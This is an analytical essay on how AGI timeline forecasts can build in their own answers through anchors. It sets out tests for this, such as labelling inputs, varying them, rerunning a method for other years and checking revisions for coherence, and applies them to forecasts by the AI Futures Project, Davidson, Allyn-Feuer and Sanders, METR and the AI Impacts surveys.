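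Public statements can also leave out what people believe. A commenter on Yudkowsky's post recalled a private talk in 2018 at which two people close to Open Philanthropy took early dates seriously but insisted on confidentiality, for fear of drawing other organisations into building AI. Open Philanthropy sometimes had a better reason for withholding its views, which was to keep grantees from adopting them. When its grantees at the research centre asked what it believed on one question, a staff member declined to answer. This protected the independence of later forecasts, though the grantee who had asked found it frustrating.

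Agreement between methods raises the same problem even when no forecaster copies another. In August 2026, Kokotajlo was struck that his time horizon, uplift and revenue anchors all gave nearly the same date for AC, although he had only guessed the parameters and had not worked out the dates in his head. He took this as a reason to be slightly more confident. That he had not worked out the dates is some reassurance against deliberate tuning. But he supplied all three arrival levels, and someone with a clear picture of the world in which AC arrives will probably choose levels that fit it. He had also based his doubling time for uplift partly on the opinions of Lifland and Greenblatt, so his agreement with Lifland is weaker evidence than agreement between independent forecasters would be.

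Kokotajlo's fourth estimate shows how an old forecast can become an anchor. The AI Futures Project compared events with its 2025 scenario and judged that AI was advancing at roughly 75% of the scenario's pace. In the scenario, this kind of coding ability arrives about 1.75 years after publication. Dividing by 0.75 gives 2.33 years, or mid-2027. The 1.75 years comes from the scenario itself, not from the comparison with events. If the scenario had included the same early milestones but put the final step a year later, the same 75% would have given late 2028.

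### Why a forecast needs inputs at all

Every conclusion depends on its premises, so it is not enough to object that a forecast's answer was already in its inputs. The same objection would rule out eclipse predictions, which astronomers calculate from measured positions and speeds. Someone can know those measurements without knowing the date of the eclipse. An anchor helps in the same way when the evidence for it is better than the evidence for the answer. The price of computing power meets this condition, but an unsupported belief that there is a 50% chance of AGI by 2050 does not.

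Davidson openly lets his view of the output influence his inputs. He writes that he sometimes constrains the inputs by asking what would be a reasonable chance of AGI by a given year, in search of "reflective equilibrium", a philosophical term for adjusting general principles and particular judgements to each other until they fit. The best example is his rejection of Laplace's rule. The rule gives a first-trial probability of 1/2, which would mean a 50% chance of AGI in the first year of research. Davidson was more confident that this was wrong than that the rule was right, so he gave up that first-trial probability.

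This is good reasoning as long as the judgement about the output is more secure than the judgements about the inputs. It becomes circular if a forecaster is unsure about 2036, adjusts the inputs until the figure for 2036 seems right, and then reports that figure as the model's result. Davidson's choice of year invites some suspicion. He used 2036 partly because Karnofsky, who then ran Open Philanthropy, had said in 2016 that transformative AI had more than a 10% chance of arriving within 20 years. Davidson's central estimate for the same deadline, 8%, is lower than his employer's public view but close to it. He gives readers what they need to discount the estimate, including a wide range around it, a warning that the inputs are highly subjective, and a tool for entering their own.

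A forecast still depends on judgement when the model leaves it out. Someone who extends METR's plain exponential has assumed that growth will not speed up or stall. Even without publishing a model, people have to decide whether to plan for AGI in the 2020s. titotal offers no alternative forecast and recommends plans that would work across a wide range of outcomes, yet he is confident that AI cannot improve itself explosively through software alone, which is also a judgement about timelines. Lifland defends publishing guessed parameters because other people can then criticise them. The AI 2027 dispute supports his argument, since titotal could identify the 10% figure only because the authors had published their method and code.

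Lifland and Kokotajlo also defended their 2025 model as the "least bad" one available, and the commenter on Yudkowsky's post said much the same of biological anchors. This defence is weaker, because it gives a forecaster who must use some model a reason to choose theirs, but doesn't show how far anyone should move towards its answer. The commenter argued that someone with only vague opinions can reasonably update a lot on a flawed argument, provided it has some connection to reality. Another participant replied that people can construct a strange argument for any date, so an argument for 2050 is barely more likely to exist if AGI is in fact coming in 2050. They largely agreed once they had defined their terms. The remaining question was how strong the argument was, which can't be settled by comparing it with worse ones.

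### A number or an interval

Some critics accept that forecasters should use probabilities but deny that weak evidence can justify a single probability. Suppose a modeller choosing a median for some quantity has no reason to prefer 40 or 50, or has reasons on both sides and no way to weigh them. These critics say the modeller should keep both values and everything between them. The forecast then becomes a set of arrival curves, with an interval of probabilities for each date.

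Using interval-valued probabilities differs from drawing a wide curve. A forecaster whose curve runs from 2028 to 2150 may be very uncertain about the date and still commit to a median of exactly 2050. A forecaster with interval-valued probabilities would say that the evidence supports any median from, say, 2040 to 2057, the range that the two types of survey question produced for HLMI. The interval can still exclude some medians. One proponent thinks current progress is fast enough to rule out a median of 2060, though not to choose among the earlier ones.

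Opponents reply that such a person is just refusing to give a median, and that forecasters have done reasonably well on events with less and less precedent. The proponent answers that the interval should widen gradually as precedents become scarcer. Good results on elections or wars don't establish how precise anyone can be about AGI, on which forecasters get hardly any feedback.

Intervals also have drawbacks. Suppose a forecaster thinks the evidence allows anything from 5% to 15% by 2030 and from 40% to 60% by 2050. If 2030 passes without AGI and the forecaster learns nothing else, the interval for 2050 runs from (0.40 − 0.15)/0.85, or 29%, to (0.60 − 0.05)/0.95, or 58%. The interval has widened from 20 points to 29, so the forecast has become less precise even though the forecaster has more information. The forecaster also has to justify the ends of the interval, such as why it stops at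 60% and not 65%. And because the interval includes values above and below 50%, it doesn't tell a person who would take some action only if the chance by 2050 were above 50% whether to take it.

Even so, when the choice between two values is arbitrary, reporting an interval is more honest than reporting a point. Halstead could have reported 60% to 70% by January 2030, with his own judgement at one end and the simulation's result at the other. Readers would have seen how much depended on an adjustment he could not itemise. Lifland agrees that nobody can estimate these parameters precisely, but he publishes single distributions because he thinks the framework is useful anyway.

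### Which anchors the objection defeats

The objection fully succeeds against a hard year-probability anchor, because the anchor is itself the answer. A forecaster who never moves it will also eventually contradict the other probabilities on the same curve. A soft year-probability anchor avoids this contradiction, but it is no more reliable than the survey, base rate or opinion it came from, and the curve adds no evidence for it.

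Threshold anchors are harder to judge. A forecaster who wants a particular date can work backwards to the threshold that gives it, but then has to defend that threshold to people who know the subject. The table lists thresholds for AC worked out backwards from dates in this way. The calculations use figures from the AI Futures Project's forecasts: a present coding uplift of 2, whose excess over 1 doubles every five months, and a time horizon of 4 hours in April 2026, which doubles every four months.

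| Date wanted for AC | Uplift the forecaster must defend | 80% time horizon the forecaster must defend |
|---|---|---|
| January 2028 | 11 | 4 weeks |
| January 2029 | 53 | 7 months |
| January 2030 | 275 | 5 years |
| January 2032 | 7,600 | 310 years |

The group's published uplift thresholds were 20 and 32, so a forecaster who proposed 275 just to get a forecast of 2030 would have to justify the difference. The time horizon anchor constrains forecasters much less. They have proposed requirements from 1.5 months to 125 years, so they could defend almost any date from early 2028 to the middle of 2031. A threshold anchor also stops being useful if the trend used with it makes the threshold irrelevant, as AI 2027's accelerating curve nearly did.

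Measured present values are the least open to this objection. METR's 4-hour figure came from timing people and testing AI systems, and researchers can check it and get the same result whether they expect AGI in 2028 or in 2100. The choice of what to measure can still presuppose the answer, though. METR's tasks are mostly well-specified software tasks, and another commenter on titotal's critique pointed out that a time horizon for writing, graphic design or forecasting would give a drastically different curve.

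## Testing and revising an anchor

A reviewer who suspects that a forecast assumes its own answer can test the anchors without guessing at anyone's motives. This section starts with the quickest tests, which need only the published inputs and a spreadsheet. Grading predictions and examining revisions can take years.

### Label every number

Every number in a forecast can be labelled imposed, assumed, fitted or implied. An imposed number comes from a scenario or another outside source, and the author holds it fixed. An assumed number is the author's own judgement. A fitted number is the value that makes the model reproduce an imposed number, and an implied number is a result of the model.

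In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) asks how long two rival countries could keep an agreement to pause AI development, and labels his inputs and results in a table along these lines. He takes an 18-month "takeoff period", from the Automated Coder (AC) to AI that surpasses scientists in every field, from an AI Futures Project scenario. He assumes that computing power doubles every six months. He fits the yield of safety research, 0.086116 a month, so that the model reproduces the scenario's 40% chance of catastrophe under strict regulation. The model then implies that the trailing country gets 81.49% of its early progress from the leader's discoveries. Gan states in the table that nobody has measured this figure directly, though its four digits make it look well established.

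The hazard in Gan's paper is the monthly chance of a catastrophe once AC exists, so a forecaster cannot use it as the rate at which AGI arrives.

Gan's numbers describe a scenario, so none of his four labels is for measurements. A timeline forecast that uses data needs a fifth label for those. The table applies every label except "imposed" to Kokotajlo's simple calculation of when AC will arrive.

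| Input | What the evidence or model gave | What Kokotajlo used |
|---|---|---|
| Present coding uplift | 1.04 to 1.2 in METR's study (measured) | 2 (assumed) |
| Doubling time of the excess over 1 | 3.5 months, from two staff surveys (fitted) | 5 months (assumed) |
| Uplift at AC | 32 in the full model (implied) | 20 (assumed) |
| Date of AC | – | Spring 2028 (implied) |

In all three rows of inputs, Kokotajlo replaced a measured, fitted or implied number with one he judged better. He gave a reason each time, and the reasons may be good. But the date rests on three assumed numbers, which a reader could easily miss in a forecast that cites a study, two surveys and a simulation.

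### Move each anchor

The reviewer finds out which inputs matter by stating a conclusion that could be false and looking for changes to the inputs that overturn it. In Gan's example, the two countries can sustain their pause for 18.9 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends this to 31.8 months, and doubling it rules out an agreement from the start. Whether any agreement is possible therefore depends on a cost that Gan assumed.

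For Kokotajlo's calculation, the conclusion might be that AC will arrive before 2030. Of the single-input changes tried earlier, only lowering present uplift to 1.04 overturns it. But changing one input at a time can make a forecast look more robust than it is. With a present uplift of 1.2 and a requirement of 32, AC arrives in August 2029. If the doubling time also rises from 5 months to an illustrative 7, AC arrives in November 2030, even though none of these three changes would overturn the conclusion alone.

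### Run the same method for another year

Some methods give a low probability, or a high one, whatever date the forecaster enters. A forecaster can detect this by running the method for a second date. Davidson rejected Laplace's rule partly because, applied in 1956, it would have given a 91% chance of AGI within ten years.

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023), in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is &lt;1% likely*, ran this test on their own method. They wrote the paper for an Open Philanthropy contest whose judges put the chance of AGI by 2043 between about 10% and 45%. The milestone was AI that can do nearly all valuable work at human cost or less, which they took to require large-scale deployment. They listed ten conditions, estimated the chance of each given the ones before it, and multiplied. The product of ten such numbers tends to be small, so they repeated the exercise for 2100 to see whether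 the method could give a high figure.

| Condition | By 2043 | By 2100 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers invent the algorithms | 60% | 85% | 1.4 |
| AI learns faster than people do | 40% | Not needed | 2.5 |
| Running costs fall below $25 an hour per human equivalent | 16% | 75% | 4.7 |
| Cheap, capable robots exist | 60% | 90% | 1.5 |
| Production of chips and power grows enough | 46% | 99% | 2.2 |
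| Regulation does not prevent it | 70% | 90% | 1.3 |
| AI does not itself cause a delay | 90% | 95% | 1.1 |
| War does not prevent it | 70% | 90% | 1.3 |
| Pandemics do not prevent it | 90% | 95% | 1.1 |
| Depressions do not prevent it | 95% | 98% | 1.0 |
| **All ten** | **0.4%** | **41%** | **102** |

The method passes, since it gives 41% when the deadline is far enough away. The ratios also show that running costs and learning speed together account for a factor of almost 12 in the hundredfold difference, compared with about 2 for all the social and political conditions combined.

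The 16% estimate for running costs relies partly on a biological anchor. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders put the human brain at 10²⁰ to 10²¹ operations a second, at least ten thousand times the 10¹⁶ that Yudkowsky quoted for Cotra's method. They gave an 80% chance that AGI would need computing power within four orders of magnitude of their estimate. Using the lower figure for the brain would raise the 16%, but even 100% would bring the total only to 2.5%. A critic would have to disagree with several of the estimates to get a total above 10%.

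The second year also has a weakness as a test, because the authors chose the 2100 figures after they had the 2043 result and presented them to show that the framework could produce a high number. The two totals imply an average hazard of about 0.02% a year up to 2043 and 0.9% a year afterwards, a 46-fold rise. Figures for a third date, such as 2060, would have shown when the authors expect most of that rise and why.

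Another useful check, found in an appendix to the paper, is to redo an argument with the outcomes divided differently. The appendix lists 20 ways the future could go without transformative AGI and 2 with it, which suggests a neutral starting guess of 9%. It also acknowledges that listing 2 without it and 20 with it would have suggested 91%. A starting guess that can change this much when the list is rewritten isn't worth using as an anchor.

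### Set the inputs before seeing the result

A forecaster who sees the predicted AGI date change while adjusting an input will find the change hard to ignore. Forecasters should therefore write down every input, dated and with a reason, before anyone runs the model. If they later change an input, they should show readers the predicted AGI date from before and after the change.

The AI Futures Project tried to work this way in its August update, except that Lifland set his uplift parameters after seeing the simple uplift model's results. This matters more than it would for most inputs because the group gives the uplift anchor the most weight.

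Hiding the output doesn't fully blind the forecasters. They knew the dates they had published in April and had read one another's reasoning. The uplift formula also has only three inputs, so anyone who has used it a few times can guess roughly what date a set of values will give.

When a result surprises its authors, that is weak evidence that they did not aim for it. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders expected an estimate below 10% and were surprised to get a fraction of 1%. A critic can still say they chose pessimistic inputs, but probably not that they tuned them to reach 0.4%.

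### Leave one anchor out and predict it

With three or more anchors, a forecaster can fit a curve to all but one and check how well it predicts the one left out. Assuming AGI arrives before 2100, the Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 panel gave a 25% chance that it arrives by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. A Weibull curve fitted to the first two points, counting from 2026, predicts 2065 for the third. A lognormal curve predicts 2070 and leaves an 11% chance of arrival after 2100, which the question excludes. The Weibull therefore describes this panel better. However, the test only measures how well a curve fits the panel's beliefs, which may be wrong about when AGI will arrive.

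The same test works on threshold anchors. Kokotajlo thinks AC corresponds to a coding uplift of 20 and an 80% time horizon of one year. His simple uplift calculation puts AC in May 2028. If the time horizon keeps doubling every 4 months from 4 hours in April 2026, it will be about 300 hours by then, or less than two months of work. The time horizon would reach one year in April 2029, which would put AC at that date instead, but uplift would have reached 85 by then.

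On plain exponential trends, each anchor misses the other by a factor of four to seven, and the dates are eleven months apart. A forecaster could reconcile them by letting the time horizon grow faster than exponentially, as the AI Futures Model allows. The gap is some reason to expect such growth, but it could equally mean that one of the two arrival levels is wrong.

### Check whether agreeing methods are independent

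The time horizon, uplift and revenue anchors gave similar dates for AC. Kokotajlo said they agreed "independently", and the AI Futures Project as a whole called the agreement a somewhat encouraging sign of robustness.

But the three methods share a good deal:

| Input | Time horizon | Coding uplift | Revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model of how effective compute grows | Shared | Shared | Shared |
| Model of how AI speeds up AI research | Shared | Shared | Shared |
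| Evidence from Anthropic | Test results for its systems, among others | Surveys of its staff | Its sales |
| Scores on a capability index | Not needed | Used to correct the doubling time | Used to link sales to capability |
| Kokotajlo's guess at the arrival level | Yes | In the simple calculation | Yes |

The three anchors differ only in how they set the level of capability at which AC arrives. The rest of the model turns that level into a date the same way for all three, so an error in its data on computing power would affect every date. The measures are also linked outside the model, since one improvement in AI coding can raise test scores, staff estimates and sales together. Anthropic's coding product alone was bringing in $2.5 billion a year by early February 2026.

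A short calculation shows how much the sharing matters. Suppose each method's date has a typical error of 12 months, and the errors of any two methods have a correlation of r. The typical error of the average of the three is then

12 × √((1 + 2r)/3) months

If the errors are independent (r = 0), the average is off by about 7 months. If r is 0.8, it is off by about 11 months, so the second and third methods barely improve the estimate. Nobody has measured r for these anchors, but they share inputs, so a high value is more plausible than zero.

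METR's November evidence soon tested the part that the methods share by pointing to faster progress than was at all likely under the August forecasts. Agreement among the three anchors could not have warned of this, because all three relied on the same account of how much AI speeds up research. Future agreement would be more informative if separate people chose the arrival levels and a second group's model turned them into dates.

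### Derive near-term predictions

A forecast for 2030 or 2050 usually implies predictions about next year. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* works out such predictions for Anthropic, which had published few of its own. In March 2025, Anthropic told the US government that it expected "powerful AI", which would match Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines, in late 2026 or early 2027. The post puts the chance of this at about 6%.

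The author assumed that powerful AI would arrive in March 2027 and worked backwards, using the AI 2027 scenario compressed to 60% of its length. On that schedule, AI would speed up research engineers 1.8 times in March 2026, almost 3 times in June and about 5 times in September, and would fully automate their work in December. But the author expected AI to speed up engineers only about 1.75 times by the end of 2026, and to typically complete tasks that take an engineer nearly a day.

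The post also set out, before the events, how each result should change people's views:

| What happens in 2026 | The author's own update | What Anthropic should do, in the author's view |
|---|---|---|
| Progress matches the author's expectations | Slightly later dates | Accept that its view was badly wrong |
| Progress matches the fast schedule through June | Chance of powerful AI by early 2027 rises from 6% to 15% | Become somewhat more confident |
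| Progress falls between the two | Earlier dates | Probably later dates |
| Progress is slower than the author expects | Later dates | Later dates, by a larger amount |

The third row seems closest to what happened. The author expected that, on the trend in METR's tests, AI would complete 16-hour tasks half the time by the end of 2026. By November, METR had measured AI doing so for tasks of about a working week. That is more than the trend predicted but less than the fast schedule, in which AI would complete most two-week tasks by June and most tasks of many months by September. The comparison is loose because METR had changed its tasks in the meantime and the schedule referred to work inside AI companies, which is probably harder.

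The speed-up of engineers was a poor test. Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold speed-up in April, ahead of even the fast schedule, but Kokotajlo's estimate of twofold in August is behind it. Both sides could claim success unless they had agreed beforehand whose estimate would count. The share of code that AI writes has a similar problem, according to the post. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, predicted in 2025 that the share would reach 90% within three to six months. But staff reported being only 20% to 40% faster when AI was probably already writing most of the code they kept, so the share is a poor measure of how much AI helps.

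### Grade them: the AI 2027 scenario

The AI Futures Project has twice compared events with its AI 2027 scenario. Its *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026) found that the quantitative measures had moved at roughly 65% of the scenario's pace. In August, the group put the pace at 70% to 90%, depending on which measures it included and how it averaged them.

If the same pace continues, the scenario's 1.75 years from publication to AC stretch accordingly:

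| Pace compared with the scenario | Implied arrival of AC |
|---|---|
| 60% | March 2028 |
| 65% | December 2027 |
| 75% | August 2027 |
| 90% | March 2027 |

(The group rounds these dates, giving 2028 for a pace of 65% and mid-2027 for 75%.)

The rise from 65% does not mean that AI sped up by the same amount, because the group had changed what it graded. It dropped the mid-2025 predictions about test scores, the late-2025 predictions about computing power, and one about the largest Chinese company's computing budget. It also began to estimate the uplift from public and internal AI systems separately. Determining whether progress accelerated between February and August would require grading both sets of measures at both dates.

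Some of the individual grades are hard to interpret. The February grading gave 17% for uplift. In a discussion on the blog Second Thoughts, one of the graders explained that the figure was low mostly because the group had revised its estimate of the starting uplift. Suppose, for illustration, that the scenario has uplift growing from 1.10 to 1.30, while true uplift grows from 1.02 to 1.14. True growth is 0.12, or 60% of the predicted 0.20. Measured from the scenario's starting value of 1.10, it is only 0.04, or 20%.

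The same grader said that the 80% for AI companies' finances averaged two predictions, one for revenue and one for market value. Revenue was ahead of the scenario and had since pulled further ahead, which the average concealed. The worst prediction in August was about how much public attention AI would get. The group wondered whether it had chosen a bad measure. The measure also probably doesn't belong in a forecast of AC, since public attention has little direct effect on what AI can do.

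*Checking in on AI-2027*, an outside check of a single score, notes that the scenario had AI agents scoring 85% on a coding test in mid-2025. The best actual result was 80% in August and 82% at the end of September, which the paper calls remarkably close. But the forecast was made only about five months ahead, and the predicted progress took at least a month longer, so the actual pace was at most 83% of the predicted one. A prediction made so shortly beforehand is also little evidence for or against the scenario's later, more contentious claims.

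Those claims are why the pace measured so far may not continue. At 75% of the scenario's pace, events had covered about a year of the scenario by mid-August 2026, leaving almost nine months before AC. AC arrives in May 2027 if the rest goes at the scenario's full speed, or in January 2028 if it goes at half speed. In the scenario, AI speeds up AI research during those last months before AC, and measurements from the earlier period barely test that.

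It also matters whose forecast the scenario represented. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), a podcast interview, Lifland said that the scenario's overall timeline was similar to Kokotajlo's median when they began writing. A pace below 100% is therefore evidence that that median was too early. It doesn't count in the same way against Lifland's own median, which was later.

Scorecards for other forecasts depend heavily on who fills them in. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) grades a 2024 essay that predicted AGI by 2027. It rates three major predictions as on track, one as clearly wrong, two as open and two as too early to grade. It also states in advance what evidence would reverse each verdict, so readers can later check the grader as well as the essay.

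### What accuracy on resolved questions can show

Reviews of forecasters' records on AI questions have reached different conclusions. Todd's review found that forecasters had underestimated progress, but Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that they had overestimated it for 2025 alone. Its author did not think forecasters as a whole should change their views much as a result. A record over one or two years depends on which questions the organisers asked and when they closed, so it is weak evidence of a lasting bias in either direction.

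Sarma and colleagues doubt that even a good record would carry over to AGI. A forecaster may be well calibrated on whether a system will pass 90% on a named test next year and badly calibrated on a vague event decades away. They add that no evidence shows whether knowledge of AI or skill at forecasting matters more here. (RAND discloses that language models did most of the drafting of this review, under human direction and checking.)

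Epoch AI gives a concrete reason to doubt the transfer. People who expected high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) before 2030 tended to predict higher test scores for 2025 than people who expected it later. But someone can agree about the scores and still expect a later date because they think test scores are a poor guide to HLMI. The author thinks this is a crucial difference between Lifland and the AI start-up Mechanize. A threshold anchor needs both the trend in scores and the level at which HLMI arrives, but resolved questions about scores can only show whether Lifland or Mechanize forecasts the trend better.

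Some forecasts of AGI itself have already resolved, but only those with early dates. *2025 in AI predictions* includes a programmer's offer to bet up to $100,000 that by the end of 2025 his company would have AGI, which he defined as proving theorems with a computer as well as he could. The company missed that deadline. Nobody can score a forecast of 2060 yet, so a list of failed predictions makes early forecasters look worse than late ones.

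Asking for probabilities removes that unfairness, but the outcome then gives very little evidence about which forecast was better. Suppose one person gave AGI a 10% chance of arriving by the end of 2025 and another gave it 1%. AGI's failure to arrive by then favours the second forecast by 0.99 to 0.90, or 1.1 to 1.

### Examine the revisions

The probability a forecaster gives today for AGI by 2050 should equal the average of the probabilities they expect to give a year from now. If they expect that average to be 60%, they should say 60% now. If they say 50% now and think there is a 60% chance that the year's news will raise their estimate to 60%, then their estimates in the remaining cases must average 35%, since 0.6 × 60% + 0.4 × 35% = 50%.

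The rule applies to the probability for a fixed date. A median can drift predictably without any mistake, because each year without AGI tends to push it later. A forecast can also widen. In an AI Futures Project discussion, a reader asked whether another year of data should narrow the project's range for AC. One of the authors replied that it should on average, but that evidence against early dates could widen the range by spreading the remaining probability over more years.

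Forecasters can also revise too much. For a coherent forecaster who starts at probability p, the squares of all the revisions until the question resolves should add up to p(1 − p) on average. At 50% this is 0.25. A revision of ten percentage points adds 0.01 to the sum, so a forecaster who revises by that much every quarter should expect the question to resolve within about six years. If the forecast is still moving by ten points a quarter after fifteen years, the forecaster has probably been overreacting to news.

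**Surveys.** The AI Impacts median for HLMI moved earlier in each of the last three surveys, by 1, 13 and 5 years. If each move were equally likely to go either way, all three would go in the same direction a quarter of the time. The median for full automation of labor first moved 28 years later, then 48 and 18 years earlier. The respondents changed from survey to survey, so this record does not show that anyone was incoherent. But a forecaster would be incoherent to adopt 2042 today while feeling sure that the next survey will give an earlier date.

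Sarma and colleagues report that Metaculus forecasts for "weak" and "strong" AGI fell from about 50 years away to about five by 2025. With a constant hazard, a median wait of 50 years gives a 6.7% chance of arrival in the next five. Raising that to 50% takes evidence about 14 times as likely if AGI will arrive within five years as if it won't. Either users saw evidence that strong, presumably in large part from ChatGPT, or their earlier forecasts were poor. The membership also changed, and new users may have brought different opinions.

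Sarma and colleagues regard the shift towards earlier dates as a strong signal because surveys, Metaculus and computing models, which they call independent methods, all moved the same way. But they also warn that forecasters and AI companies share social networks and incentives, which can lead them all to make the same error. If every method reacted to the same few AI systems, their agreement is much weaker evidence than three independent results would be.

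Forecasts of human-level AI have tended to put it the same distance away, whenever they were made. Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala collected 95 predictions of when it would arrive, and experts and non-experts both most often put it 15 to 25 years ahead. Sarma and colleagues cite Armstrong and Sotala's conclusion that expert forecasts were "indistinguishable from non-expert predictions and past failed predictions".

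Someone who assumes a constant hazard of about 3.5% a year can always say "20 years" without contradiction. But if that had been the true hazard since 1956, the chance of seeing no AGI by the end of 2026 would be only 9%. This is a reason to be wary of forecasts that choose a comfortable number of years instead of a date. The AI Impacts medians for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) were 45 and 38 years ahead in 2016 and 2022, then 24 and 18 years ahead in the next two surveys, so the latest two are in or near the familiar range. If respondents have a date in mind, a survey in 2030 should find a median of about 12 years, unless they have learned something new. If the median is 18 years again, they may be choosing a number of years instead.

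Kokotajlo's dates have moved both ways. According to Sarma and colleagues, his estimate for AGI moved from about 2027 to about 2030 in late 2025. In April 2026, his median for AC moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's moved from early 2032 to mid-2030. The AI Futures Project introduced the April change by reminding readers that it had promised to update in both directions. We would expect a coherent forecaster to have a mixed record like this, although the changes of milestone make the series hard to follow. In January 2026, the group published a post to correct misunderstandings about how its forecasts had changed.

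The reasons for a revision also need checking, because the same evidence can be counted twice. Kokotajlo made two changes in April partly because of Claude Opus 4.6. It led him to require a shorter time horizon for AC, and its test result helped persuade the group that time horizons were growing faster. He counted the same evidence twice if the model impressed him because its measured horizon was long, but not if it was more useful than that horizon would suggest.

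The AI Futures Project gave another reason in April, which applies the coherence rule well. Some researchers at AI companies expected AC by 2029. The group reasoned that if none of them had, that would have been good evidence against such an early date, so the fact that some did must be evidence for it. This is correct, but the two need not be equally strong evidence. Suppose there is a 99% chance that some researchers would predict AC by 2029 if it were coming by then, and a 90% chance if it were not. Their prediction then favours the early date by only 1.1 to 1, whereas the absence of any such prediction would have counted against it by 10 to 1. The group accordingly gave such claims little weight.

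Forecasters sometimes revise without any news. In the AI Futures Project discussion of the April update, one forecaster first placed their views between Kokotajlo's and Lifland's. After looking at the numbers more carefully, they decided they were close to Lifland on both milestones, and admitted that their views were not very stable on reflection. Forecasters can measure this instability by answering the same questions again a few weeks later without looking at their earlier answers. If the median moves by two years when nothing has happened, a later revision of one year is too small to show that the evidence has changed.
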